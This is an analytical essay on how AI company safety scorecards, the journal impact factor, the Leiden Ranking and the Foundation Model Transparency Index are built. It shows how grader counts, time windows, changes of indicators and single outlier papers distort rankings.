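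Current Harms is the domain that correlates least with the overall score. It is also the only one in which grades depend heavily on how the models behave. Grades in the other five depend mostly on what a company discloses, promises or has organised. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- for Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. This could mean that good policies and well-behaved models are partly separate achievements, so averaging the two would hide useful information. But with only nine companies, the evidence is weak. If Z.ai and Alibaba had also got a D-, the squared correlation between Current Harms and the overall score would have been about 0.9, close to that of the other domains.

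### How many reviewers stand behind a grade

An average of 2.0 could come from reviewers who all gave a C or from a panel split evenly between A and F. The institute doesn't report the range of grades or how many people graded each domain.

The Summer 2025 panel had six members, but the decimals in the scores suggest that far fewer graded any one domain. The average of two letter values always has a 0 or a 5 in its second decimal place, and so do all 35 scores outside Existential Safety. If six people had graded each domain, roughly two thirds of the averages should have ended in some other digit. The Existential Safety scores include 0.23, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.77, which fit the average of three grades.

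If two people graded Risk Assessment, they disagreed widely. Google DeepMind's 1.8 could only be the average of a C+ and a D+, and OpenAI's 2.2 would have to be the average of a B- and a C-, or of two grades even further apart. The institute could confirm or refute this inference by publishing the number of graders.

The same test is impossible for 2026, but the number of graders matters more there because some gaps are so small. If two people grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by one step, from a C to a C+, the domain score rises by 0.15 and the overall score by 0.025. That would have been enough to put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, or to give OpenAI a C+ overall. If all seven reviewers had graded the domain, the same change would have added only 0.007 to the overall score, and OpenAI would have needed three such changes.

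The reviewers' written comments show some of the disagreement hidden by the averages. For Governance & Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Alibaba, which reviewers criticised for documented retaliation against a whistleblower, got a slightly higher grade, a D-. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since the domain also covers company structure and whistleblowing policy, but readers can't see how they weighed these factors.

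### Changes between editions

The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that the index can track companies over time, but the panel, the list of companies and the indicators have changed with every edition.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ (2.64) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) |
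| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |

Anthropic had the highest grade in the last three editions, and its score barely moved. OpenAI's hardly moved either between the last two, from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 2.28. But 2.3 is the boundary between C and C+, so the Summer 2026 table shows OpenAI with a lower grade and a downward arrow. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and Alibaba 0.11 without getting an arrow, because neither crossed a boundary. (The text of the same report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, which contradicts its own table.)

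OpenAI's overall score changed by only 0.03, but its letter grade fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed the same in one. These changes may partly reflect what OpenAI did and partly who was grading. Two of the eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the summer panel, and Robert Trager had joined it. The institute had also added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. Given these changes to the panel and the indicators, a difference of 0.03 is too small to attribute to OpenAI.

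The Risk Assessment grades are a stronger hint that the standard changed. In the Future of Life Institute's winter scorecard, Z.ai got a D+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D. By summer all three had an F. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+, and xAI slipped as well, so six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower letter grade. All six companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly, but a stricter panel would have produced the same pattern, and so would reviewers who expected more of companies as their models became more powerful. Comparing only the grades from the six people who served on both panels would help separate these explanations, but those grades are confidential.

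Ranks can also confuse readers. Meta would have risen from sixth to fourth even without improving, because its winter score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in the summer. xAI lost 0.52 points and fell three places, while DeepSeek lost 0.55 points and fell only one. In the winter edition, the companies from fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points of each other, so small differences could move a company several places. The institute nevertheless promotes changes in rank, and announced the Summer 2025 edition under the headline *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

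A domain can keep its name while its indicators change, so its grades may not be comparable across editions. In Summer 2025, Governance & Accountability included lobbying on safety laws, and reviewers gave it considerable weight. By the winter edition, the institute had moved policy engagement to Information Sharing. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- between those two editions, and the move could explain part of the drop, because reviewers had praised the company on that indicator.

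### Credit for cooperating with the institute

Information Sharing includes an indicator for answering the institute's own survey. One argument for this is that the questions cover topics on which companies publish little, such as whistleblowing and the internal use of new models, and the institute publishes the answers in full. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release from the institute, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the higher response rate "shows that they care", though companies may also have responded to improve their grades.

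If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, moving from an F to an A on the survey would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. The survey can also affect other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind, which had not published a whistleblowing policy, used it to supply details that reviewers could credit under Governance & Accountability. Candid answers can also hurt a company. OpenAI disclosed in its answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the institute entered this in the grading sheets.

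The 2025 results suggest that the direct reward for answering the survey is small. Anthropic got an A- for Information Sharing in Summer 2025 without answering it, and got the same grade that winter, when it did answer.

The indicator for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 is harder to justify. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute itself organised the statement, but the grading sheets do not mention this. The institute argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That may be a good reason to value endorsement, but a company could disclose everything about its models and still oppose a ban. The indicator therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of information sharing.

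Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader recorded as having signed the statement. The sheets also list six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI as signatories, none of them in corporate leadership. Reviewers can't have given Zhang's signature much weight, because Z.ai's grade for the domain was only a D. But even a small weight could have affected the ranking, since Z.ai finished just 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which had neither answered the survey nor endorsed the statement. Z.ai had done both.

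### Reliance on other rankings

The institute chose which companies to grade partly from the Chatbot Arena rankings of April 11, 2026. It also considered evidence of continued investment in advanced models and applied a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research.

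Any errors in Chatbot Arena's rankings can therefore affect which companies appear in the index. They do not directly affect the scores, because reviewers grade companies against absolute standards. An advantage of this method is that adding Mistral in 2026 could not change the other eight companies' scores in the way that Cedar's new teachers lowered Alder's.

However, the institute selects companies by the performance of their released models, so in Summer 2025 it left out Safe Superintelligence Inc., which aims to build very advanced AI but had not released a model. A company that kept its most dangerous systems to itself could escape grading for the same reason.

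The grades also rely on other organisations' work. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are safety benchmarks from outside groups, and one reviewer warned that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". For Safety Frameworks, the institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of AI companies. In 2025 the institute imported SaferAI's assessment, but by 2026 its own panel did all the scoring. For Existential Safety, the institute uses a list of safety research kept by Zach Stein-Perlman's AILabWatch and has added newer papers and more companies. When two scorecards agree about a company, readers should therefore check whether both used the same evidence.

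### The case for expert discretion

The institute lets reviewers choose their own weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. This can be useful. Meta's written whistleblowing policy, for example, scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. A reviewer can decide that such conduct makes a policy nearly worthless, whereas a fixed formula would have averaged the two.

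How much one indicator matters can also depend on another. One reviewer in Summer 2025 emphasised how companies treat and govern risks, reasoning that a good understanding of risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. A weighted average can't represent this kind of dependence between indicators.

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation at the level of the indicators, because the AI Safety Index has no stated weights for them. Critics could show that the Times weights were misleading because those weights were public and could be compared with each indicator's actual influence. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert judgement and consistent grades, and in 2025 it said that flexible weighting might introduce inconsistencies.

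The institute acknowledges other limits. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It can't assess spending on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely publish those figures. Safety culture may matter a great deal but is hard to document. In 2025 the institute also called its method "rather Western-centric" because it rewards voluntary self-regulation. This is less common in China, where companies already face rules on generative AI. Reviewers now receive a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, but they decide how much to allow for the difference.

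### Criticism from outside

Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A severe panel would lower every company's grade without changing their order much, so this criticism applies more to the C+ than to the ranking. The grading of positions on regulation is an exception, because reviewers' politics could favour one company over another. In Summer 2025 the panel lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against laws such as the EU AI Act and gave Anthropic credit for partly endorsing a California safety bill. Someone who thought those laws were badly written would object to counting opposition to them as a safety failing.

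According to the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute chose the first panel mainly from universities to reduce conflicts of interest. Academics are less likely than industry employees to profit from a company's grade. But they can still have strong views about what companies should do, as can campaigners such as Sneha Revanur, who has been a reviewer for every edition and whose organisation, Encode, advocates AI regulation.

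Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Its models are open-weight, so customers can download and modify them and, in Mistral's view, add the safety controls they need. The objection has some basis, since reviewers in 2025 criticised Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) for releasing model weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The reviewers also credited the three companies with better privacy for people who run the models themselves.

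But open weights can explain only part of Mistral's result. They matter most for Current Harms, where Mistral got an F. If it had got a C- there, as Z.ai and Alibaba did, its overall score would be at most 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral also had not published a safety framework or answered the survey, and a company that releases open weights can do both.

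## The journal impact factor and the years it counts

The grades in the AI Safety Index depend partly on when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Researchers have studied this effect of timing most closely in the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in one year. One paper can multiply a journal's impact factor by 25, but the effect disappears two years later.

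Eugene Garfield and his colleague Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor in the 1960s to help choose journals for the *Science Citation Index*. Since 1975, it has appeared in *Journal Citation Reports*, an annual publication now owned by the data company Clarivate. Librarians use it to manage their collections, and universities often use it to judge researchers by the journals they publish in.

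### How one paper changes the figure

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2025) defines the impact factor for 2024 as

citations in 2024 to anything the journal published in 2022 and 2023 / number of articles and reviews it published in 2022 and 2023

Suppose a journal published 100 papers in those two years and each was cited twice in 2024. Its impact factor is 200 / 100 = 2.0. If it had published one more paper in 2023 that was cited 5,000 times in 2024, the figure would be 5,200 / 101 = 51.5. That paper would also count towards the 2025 impact factor, which covers papers from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 impact factor covers only papers from 2024 and 2025, so it would drop back to 2.0 if the rest of the journal hadn't changed, even if researchers still cited the 2023 paper 5,000 times a year.

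Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper*, gives a formula for the effect. If a journal has *N* papers and an impact factor of *f*, another paper with *c* citations changes the impact factor by

(*c* − *f*) / (*N* + 1)

In the example, that is 4,998 / 101, or 49.5. A journal with 10,000 papers and the same average would gain only 0.5 from the same paper.

### George Sheldrick's history of SHELX

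Something very similar happened to *Acta Crystallographica Section A*. In January 2008, George Sheldrick of the University of Göttingen published a short history there of SHELX, his set of programs for working out crystal structures. According to the journal's publisher, the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), Sheldrick noted that the paper might serve as a general citation for anyone who used the programs.

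Crystallographers took up the suggestion. The journal's impact factor rose from about 2 to 49.9 for 2009 and about 54 for 2010, above those of *Nature* and *Science*. The journal's editorial *SHELX makes an impact* (2010) attributed the rise mainly to this paper and predicted that the figure would return to between 2.0 and 2.5 once the paper left the window. It also explained that before 2008 users had typically cited the unpublished programs. More than 43,000 articles in the publisher's journals had referred to SHELX over the years. The jump therefore reflected a new way of acknowledging software that crystallographers had relied on for decades, and it gave almost no information about the journal's other papers.

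A single paper later raised the same journal's average again. *How a Single Paper Affects the Impact Factor* (2019) calculates that the journal's average for 2017 was 7.62, but would have been 2.05 without the journal's most-cited paper.

Sheldrick's history also changed the University of Göttingen's position in the Leiden Ranking. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues, 2012) ranked 500 universities on papers published from 2005 to 2009, counting citations until the end of 2010. One of its measures divides each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, and averages the results for each university, so a university at the world average scores 1.

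Göttingen scored 2.04 and came second, behind MIT with 2.17. Without Sheldrick's paper, which had over 16,000 citations by then, Göttingen would have scored 1.09 and come 219th. Every university in the ranking had published about 3,200 papers or more, yet one paper accounted for nearly half of Göttingen's score. Adjusting for field didn't prevent this, because the final step was still an average.

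### Why averages of citations are unstable

A paper can't have fewer than zero citations, but there is no upper limit. Most papers get a few, while a handful get hundreds or thousands and pull the average well above what is typical. In the invented journal, 100 of the 101 papers have two citations each, so the median (the value in the middle of the list) is 2, but the average is 51.5.

Real journals have the same pattern in a milder form. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, found that in most journals only around 30% of papers had as many citations as the journal's impact factor. Only 1.3% of journals had at least half of their papers reach it. The impact factor is therefore a poor guide to how many citations a particular paper will get.

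Antonoyiannakis measured how much the most-cited papers in 11,639 journals raised each journal's citation average, using citations from 2017. The top paper raised the average by more than 25% in 818 journals, and the top three together raised it by more than 50% in 1,292. The *Journal of Statistical Software* had an average of 21.6, which would have been 5.8 without one paper. The effect is largest in small journals, and half of all journals publish fewer than 130 articles and reviews in two years. In a small enough journal, even a paper with few citations can raise the average substantially. Among the 100 journals with the largest percentage increases, 75 had a top paper with fewer than ten citations.

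Antonoyiannakis also argues that journals with high impact factors stay small to protect their scores, since each additional paper of ordinary quality lowers the average. The formula does give editors this incentive, but it isn't evidence that they act on it. Antonoyiannakis is an editor at *Physical Review B*, a very large journal that is at a disadvantage when journals are compared by impact factor.

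### Fields that cite slowly

The impact factor's two-year window is short for most fields and very short for some. Larivière and Sugimoto followed papers published in 1985 for 30 years.

| Field | Share of citations received in the first two years | Years needed to receive half |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 16% | 9 |
| Biomedical research | 15% | 8 |
| Social sciences | 8% | 14 |
| Psychology | 7% | 13 |

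Physics papers had more citations than psychology papers for the first five years, but psychology papers had more in the end. A two-year window therefore ranks the two fields in the wrong order if the aim is to measure lasting use.

Since 2007, *Journal Citation Reports* has also included a five-year impact factor, which covers papers from the previous five years. The longer window can change how journals rank, as in this example of two invented journals. Both publish the same number of papers every year, and the middle columns give citations per paper in one year, by the paper's age.

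| Journal | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Two-year figure | Five-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Sociology | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Larivière and Sugimoto describe a real reversal of this kind. Papers in the *Lancet*, a medical journal, were cited more on average than papers in the *American Sociological Review* over two or three years, but less over a longer period. The official impact factor for 2016 was 47.8 for the *Lancet* and 4.4 for the *American Sociological Review*.

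Within a single field, the window seems to matter much less. *Empirical study of journal impact factors* (Campanario, 2011) reports that about 72% of journals scored higher with the five-year window, but that the overall distribution of scores was very similar. *Impact maturity times and citation time windows* (Dorta-González and Dorta-González, 2013) cites earlier studies in which the two windows gave statistically the same ranking within a subject. These results describe journals as a group, and individual journals can still change rank.

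The best defence of the short window comes from Van Leeuwen (2012), a former critic. *Discussing some basic critique on Journal Impact Factors* compared journals' citation totals from one year to the next in five fields. The correlation between the second and third years was above 0.9 for most groups of journals, but 0.74 for the smallest journals in library science. Van Leeuwen concluded that early citations predict later ones well. But each year's total included all the citations counted in the previous year's, which makes a high correlation likely. Van Leeuwen also compared journals only within the same field, so the result doesn't answer the complaint about physics and psychology.

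Dorta-González and Dorta-González propose scoring each journal on whichever two consecutive years of papers give it the highest average. In the table, biomedicine would keep its 4.0 and sociology would get 5.0. In their sample of 618 journals from eight subjects, the method reduced the differences between fields relative to those within fields. However, a declining journal could still score well on papers from its better years.

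A longer window wouldn't prevent a jump like *Acta Crystallographica*'s either. If the invented journal publishes 50 ordinary papers a year, the paper with 5,000 annual citations would raise its five-year figure from 2.0 to 21.9. The jump is smaller than under the two-year window, but it lasts five years.

### The dispute over what to count

The impact factor's numerator counts citations to everything in the journal, but its denominator counts only articles and reviews. Editorials, letters and news items can therefore add citations without adding to the number of papers. Clarivate defends counting every citation by arguing that each one acknowledges the journal's influence. That is a reasonable argument for the numerator, but it doesn't explain why the denominator leaves out some of the cited items.

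Larivière and Sugimoto published enough data to estimate how much this matters for *Nature* and *Science*, which print a lot of such material. They also counted incomplete citations, which name the journal but contain a mistake, such as a wrong volume number. Most of these were probably meant for ordinary papers. The table adds each kind of citation in turn and divides the total by the number of articles and reviews.

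| Citations included, 2016 | *Nature* | *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| To articles and reviews | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| Plus incomplete citations | 36.6 | 33.1 |
| Plus citations to editorials, letters and news | 39.5 | 36.4 |
| Published impact factor | 40.1 | 37.2 |

The published figures for *Nature* and *Science* are 21% and 27% higher than those in the first row. Free citations may account for only part of this difference, though critics could easily blame them for all of it. If the incomplete citations belong to ordinary papers, editorials and similar items add only about 8% for *Nature* and 10% for *Science*. Most journals print less of this material. Across all journals, the official figure and one based only on articles and reviews had a squared correlation of 0.96.

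Publishers still have reason to dispute the classification. If Clarivate reclassified 20 of a journal's 100 papers as editorials, the journal's impact factor would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 without any new citations. Clarivate classifies each section of a journal by features such as abstracts, length and reference lists, and accepts requests to reclassify items until August 1 each year.

### Counting the most-cited 10%

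In response to the Göttingen result, Waltman and colleagues changed the main measure in their ranking to the share of a university's papers that are among the 10% most cited of the same field, year and type. Sheldrick's paper counts as one highly cited paper on this measure, whether it has 500 citations or 16,000. For a university with 5,000 papers, it would add 0.02 percentage points to the share. Göttingen came 238th, close to its rank on the citation average when Sheldrick's paper is excluded.

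The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but the choice made little difference. Across the 500 universities, results with a threshold of 5% or 20% had a correlation of 0.99 with those at 10%. The new measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the average it replaced, so the change mattered very little for most universities, although it mattered a great deal for Göttingen.

The measure ignores how far a paper is above the threshold. This works for comparing universities, because one extraordinary paper is little evidence about the thousands of others. A safety score that ignored how extreme a result was would work badly if that result were a catastrophic failure.

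### How stability intervals work

The Leiden Ranking also began to publish stability intervals, which show how much a score depends on the particular papers that happen to be in the data. For a university with *n* papers, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw *n* papers at random from the university's own papers, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some papers will appear several times and others not at all.
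2. Calculate the university's score from this sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 1,000 scores.
4. Put the scores in order and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the stability interval.

Göttingen's average had an interval from 1.06 to 3.95. The interval is so wide because the score depends mainly on how many times Sheldrick's paper appears in a sample. The probability of each number of appearances is nearly the same for any large *n*, and the published scores with and without the paper imply that each appearance adds about 0.95.

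| Copies of Sheldrick's paper | Share of samples | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.04 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.99 |
| 3 | 6% | 3.94 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 4.89 or more |

The bottom of the interval comes from samples without the paper, and the top from samples with three copies of it. Most of the 50 highest-scoring universities had narrow intervals. The other clear exception was Utrecht, whose wide interval, from 1.24 to 1.86, was also due to one paper.

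The procedure only resamples papers, so even a narrow interval leaves out the uncertainty from choices of method. For example, 9.9% of the English-language papers from Lille 2 University in France were in the top 10%, but the figure fell to 6.9% when Waltman and colleagues included papers in other languages.

The current ranking still uses both fixes. Leiden Ranking's *Indicators* (2025) describes the same kind of interval, and the main ranking page no longer shows the averages.

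### Changes to Journal Citation Reports

Since 2021 Clarivate has also published the Journal Citation Indicator, which adjusts for field and covers three years of papers. The adjustment makes comparisons between fields fairer, but the indicator is still an average, so one heavily cited paper can distort it, just as it can distort the impact factor.

In 2023 Clarivate cut the impact factor from three decimal places to one. Its *JCR Reference Guide 2023* says that this "removes false precision". *A primer on ties in the JCR* (2023), also from Clarivate, adds that more journals now tie, which should encourage people to look at other information. Even one decimal place is often too precise. In the 2017 data, 3,881 journals, a third of the total, each had a single paper that raised the journal's citation average by more than 0.1.

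Since 2025, the impact factor has excluded citations to and from retracted papers but kept the papers themselves in the denominator, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025*. Retracting a heavily cited paper can therefore lower a journal's impact factor. Only about 20,000 of the 4.6 million citations used in the previous year's figures, or 0.4%, involved retracted work. Research Information's *Evolving to protect the integrity of the scholarly record* puts the share of journals affected at 1%. Retractions usually take years, so many papers will have left the two-year window before the rule can apply to them.

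Clarivate also withholds the impact factor for a year from journals with abnormal citation patterns, including those that appear to trade citations in "citation cartels." Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) covers 22,643 journals and now labels those whose figures are delayed by missing data. It made no major change to the calculation. The main figure is still a two-year average, so another paper like Sheldrick's could raise a small journal's impact factor to 50.

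### The window of an AI score

Scores for AI companies and models also cover a limited period, which depends on when the evidence was collected, which model versions were tested and how long each result stays listed.

The cut-off for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index was June 3, so neither a safety framework published on June 4 nor a serious incident that day could have affected a company's score until the next edition. A single cut-off date also leaves less time for problems to emerge in newer models. By June 3, a model released in May had been in use for a few weeks, and one released the previous summer for most of a year. If the newer model has fewer reported incidents, it may be safer, or people may not have had time to find its faults. Psychology papers similarly have few citations after two years because other researchers have not had enough time to cite them.

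A test result applies to the version of the model tested. Companies often update or replace their models, so a score listed under a product's name may describe a version that customers no longer use. An average of several benchmarks can combine results from different versions.

How long a result counts matters most after a serious failure, such as the one involving Grok that contributed to xAI's F for Current Harms. If the failure counts in only one edition, the grade can recover even if the company doesn't improve its safeguards. If it counts forever, the grade will eventually reflect the company's history more than its current conduct, much as the Shanghai ranking still gave universities credit for prizes won in the 1910s.

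## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and scorecards that disagree

A company's score can also change because its graders changed their questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced most of its questions in 2025, and its average fell from 58 to 41 out of 100. But the index also changed which companies it covered, and that accounts for about two thirds of the fall.

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that people adapt to many uses. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each developer discloses and give one point for each yes. The questions cover the resources that go into a model (such as training data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after its release. In 2025, 12 questions were about how companies acquire data and three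 were about accountability, so data acquisition had four times the weight.

### Three editions

The researchers wanted the index to encourage disclosure as well as measure it, as they explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
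| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 developers, researchers' search for the other 6 |

In 2023 Meta came first and Amazon came last with 12 points. In 2025 IBM came first with the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points each. Six companies were in all three editions.

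| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 was real. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers assessed AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, on the same model in both editions, yet its score rose from 25 to 75. New disclosures earned about half of those 75 points, too few to explain the whole gain, so the researchers' first search may have missed information that was already public.

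### Why the average fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored nine companies from the 2024 edition and four newcomers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The average for the nine returning companies fell from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by 17 points. The rest of the drop came from replacing five developers that had averaged about 63 with the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5.

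Even the six-point fall combines the effects of several changes. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and only nine stayed the same. Some indicators became stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. A developer that rents computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

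The source of the evidence changed too. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six, whose information the researchers searched for themselves, averaged 25. Part of that gap probably reflects how open the companies are. On six indicators for information that is public by nature, such as terms of use, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. But the search also missed information. When the researchers had an AI agent repeat it, the agent found more on an average of 13 indicators per company, though some of that might not have earned a point. Companies' replies to their draft scores then raised the average by nearly ten points.

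The French company Mistral fell from 55 points in 2024 to 18 in 2025, but the reasons are hard to separate because several things changed between the two scores. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the researchers switched from one of its open-weight models to a closed one and changed the questions.

The unchanged indicators give better evidence that some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Wan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the decline, so they don't show how common it was. Scoring the 2025 disclosures on the old questions as well would have given a better estimate. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions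 the new criteria before giving the fall in the average, but a reader who sees only the headline will assume that the companies caused the whole fall.

### EleutherAI's critique

In 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a critique of the index's first edition, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. In it, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index really measured how well a company documented a commercial product.

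Their best example was OpenAI's GPT-4. It got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made GPT-4. The critics thought a transparency index for researchers should give it zero. The first edition gave separate points for stating which kinds of input a model accepts and which kinds of output it produces, which any user can see.

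They also objected that many questions suited models that a company hosts online better than models that anyone can download. The first edition asked whether users could appeal against enforcement of the usage policy and how many people the model affected. The makers of BLOOM-Z, an open research model, had no service to police and no way to count its users. EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to BLOOM-Z, and at least seven points it should have received for its licence terms. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so their corrected score of 85% for it is not independent, but anyone can check whether a question makes sense for a downloadable model.

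The index's creators replied that a developer could earn six points by releasing a model's weights. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI hadn't released its weights. The index's creators also said that a developer that didn't store or sell user data could get points by saying so. That is reasonable for a company filling in a questionnaire, but BLOOM-Z's makers could not have known which denials would later earn points.

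EleutherAI also objected that overlapping questions gave some topics extra weight. For example, the first edition had separate points for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them, and having an outside group evaluate them.

The 2025 edition fixed some of these problems. To earn the single point for basic facts, a company must now disclose its model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. OpenAI got none of the four points for information about its model. Wan and colleagues merged the overlapping questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness. They also reported how much companies' replies had changed the scores, information that EleutherAI had complained was missing. Lambert was one of three outside experts who reviewed the new indicators.

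The Foundation Model Transparency Index solved its problem with research models by leaving out nonprofit and academic developers. Its questions now fit companies better, but it can no longer show how much more a research project might disclose. New questions about organisation charts and product plans also move it further towards measuring companies. Releasing weights, releasing code and giving outsiders access to training data still earn only one point each.

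### Three other scorecards

The French nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means exemplary implementation (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks for SaferAI. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%.

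Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) scores companies in seven categories, with weights from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mainly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

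The Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on how well they kept a promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

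The next table shows the five companies that the transparency index, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all scored in 2025. The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch figures are from July.

| Company | Transparency index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 35% | 27% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | 17% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 5% |
| xAI | 14 | 18% | 3% |

The transparency index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI all put Anthropic first and xAI last. The first two also match on the rest of the order, but SaferAI puts Google DeepMind fourth.

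### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms and found correlations between agencies of 0.38 to 0.71, whereas the correlation for credit ratings was 0.99. It distinguished three causes of disagreement: agencies may cover different subjects (scope), assess the same subject differently (measurement), or give it a different weight.

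Suppose two invented scorecards rate the same AI company.

| | Scorecard A | Scorecard B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | 80, weight 60% | 40, weight 50% |
| Whistleblowing | 40, weight 40% | Not covered |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 10, weight 50% |
| Total | 64 | 25 |

The totals differ by 39 points. Whistleblowing adds 16 points to A's total and lobbying adds 5 to B's, so scope accounts for 11 points of the difference. Measurement accounts for another 22, which is the 40-point difference in risk-testing scores multiplied by 55%, the average of the two weights. The remaining 6 points come from the different weights for risk testing.

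To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%.

These shares depend partly on the categories. If only identical indicators had counted as the same subject, the agencies would have had no subjects in common, and differences in scope would have explained all of the disagreement. However, another organisation's list of categories gave similar results.

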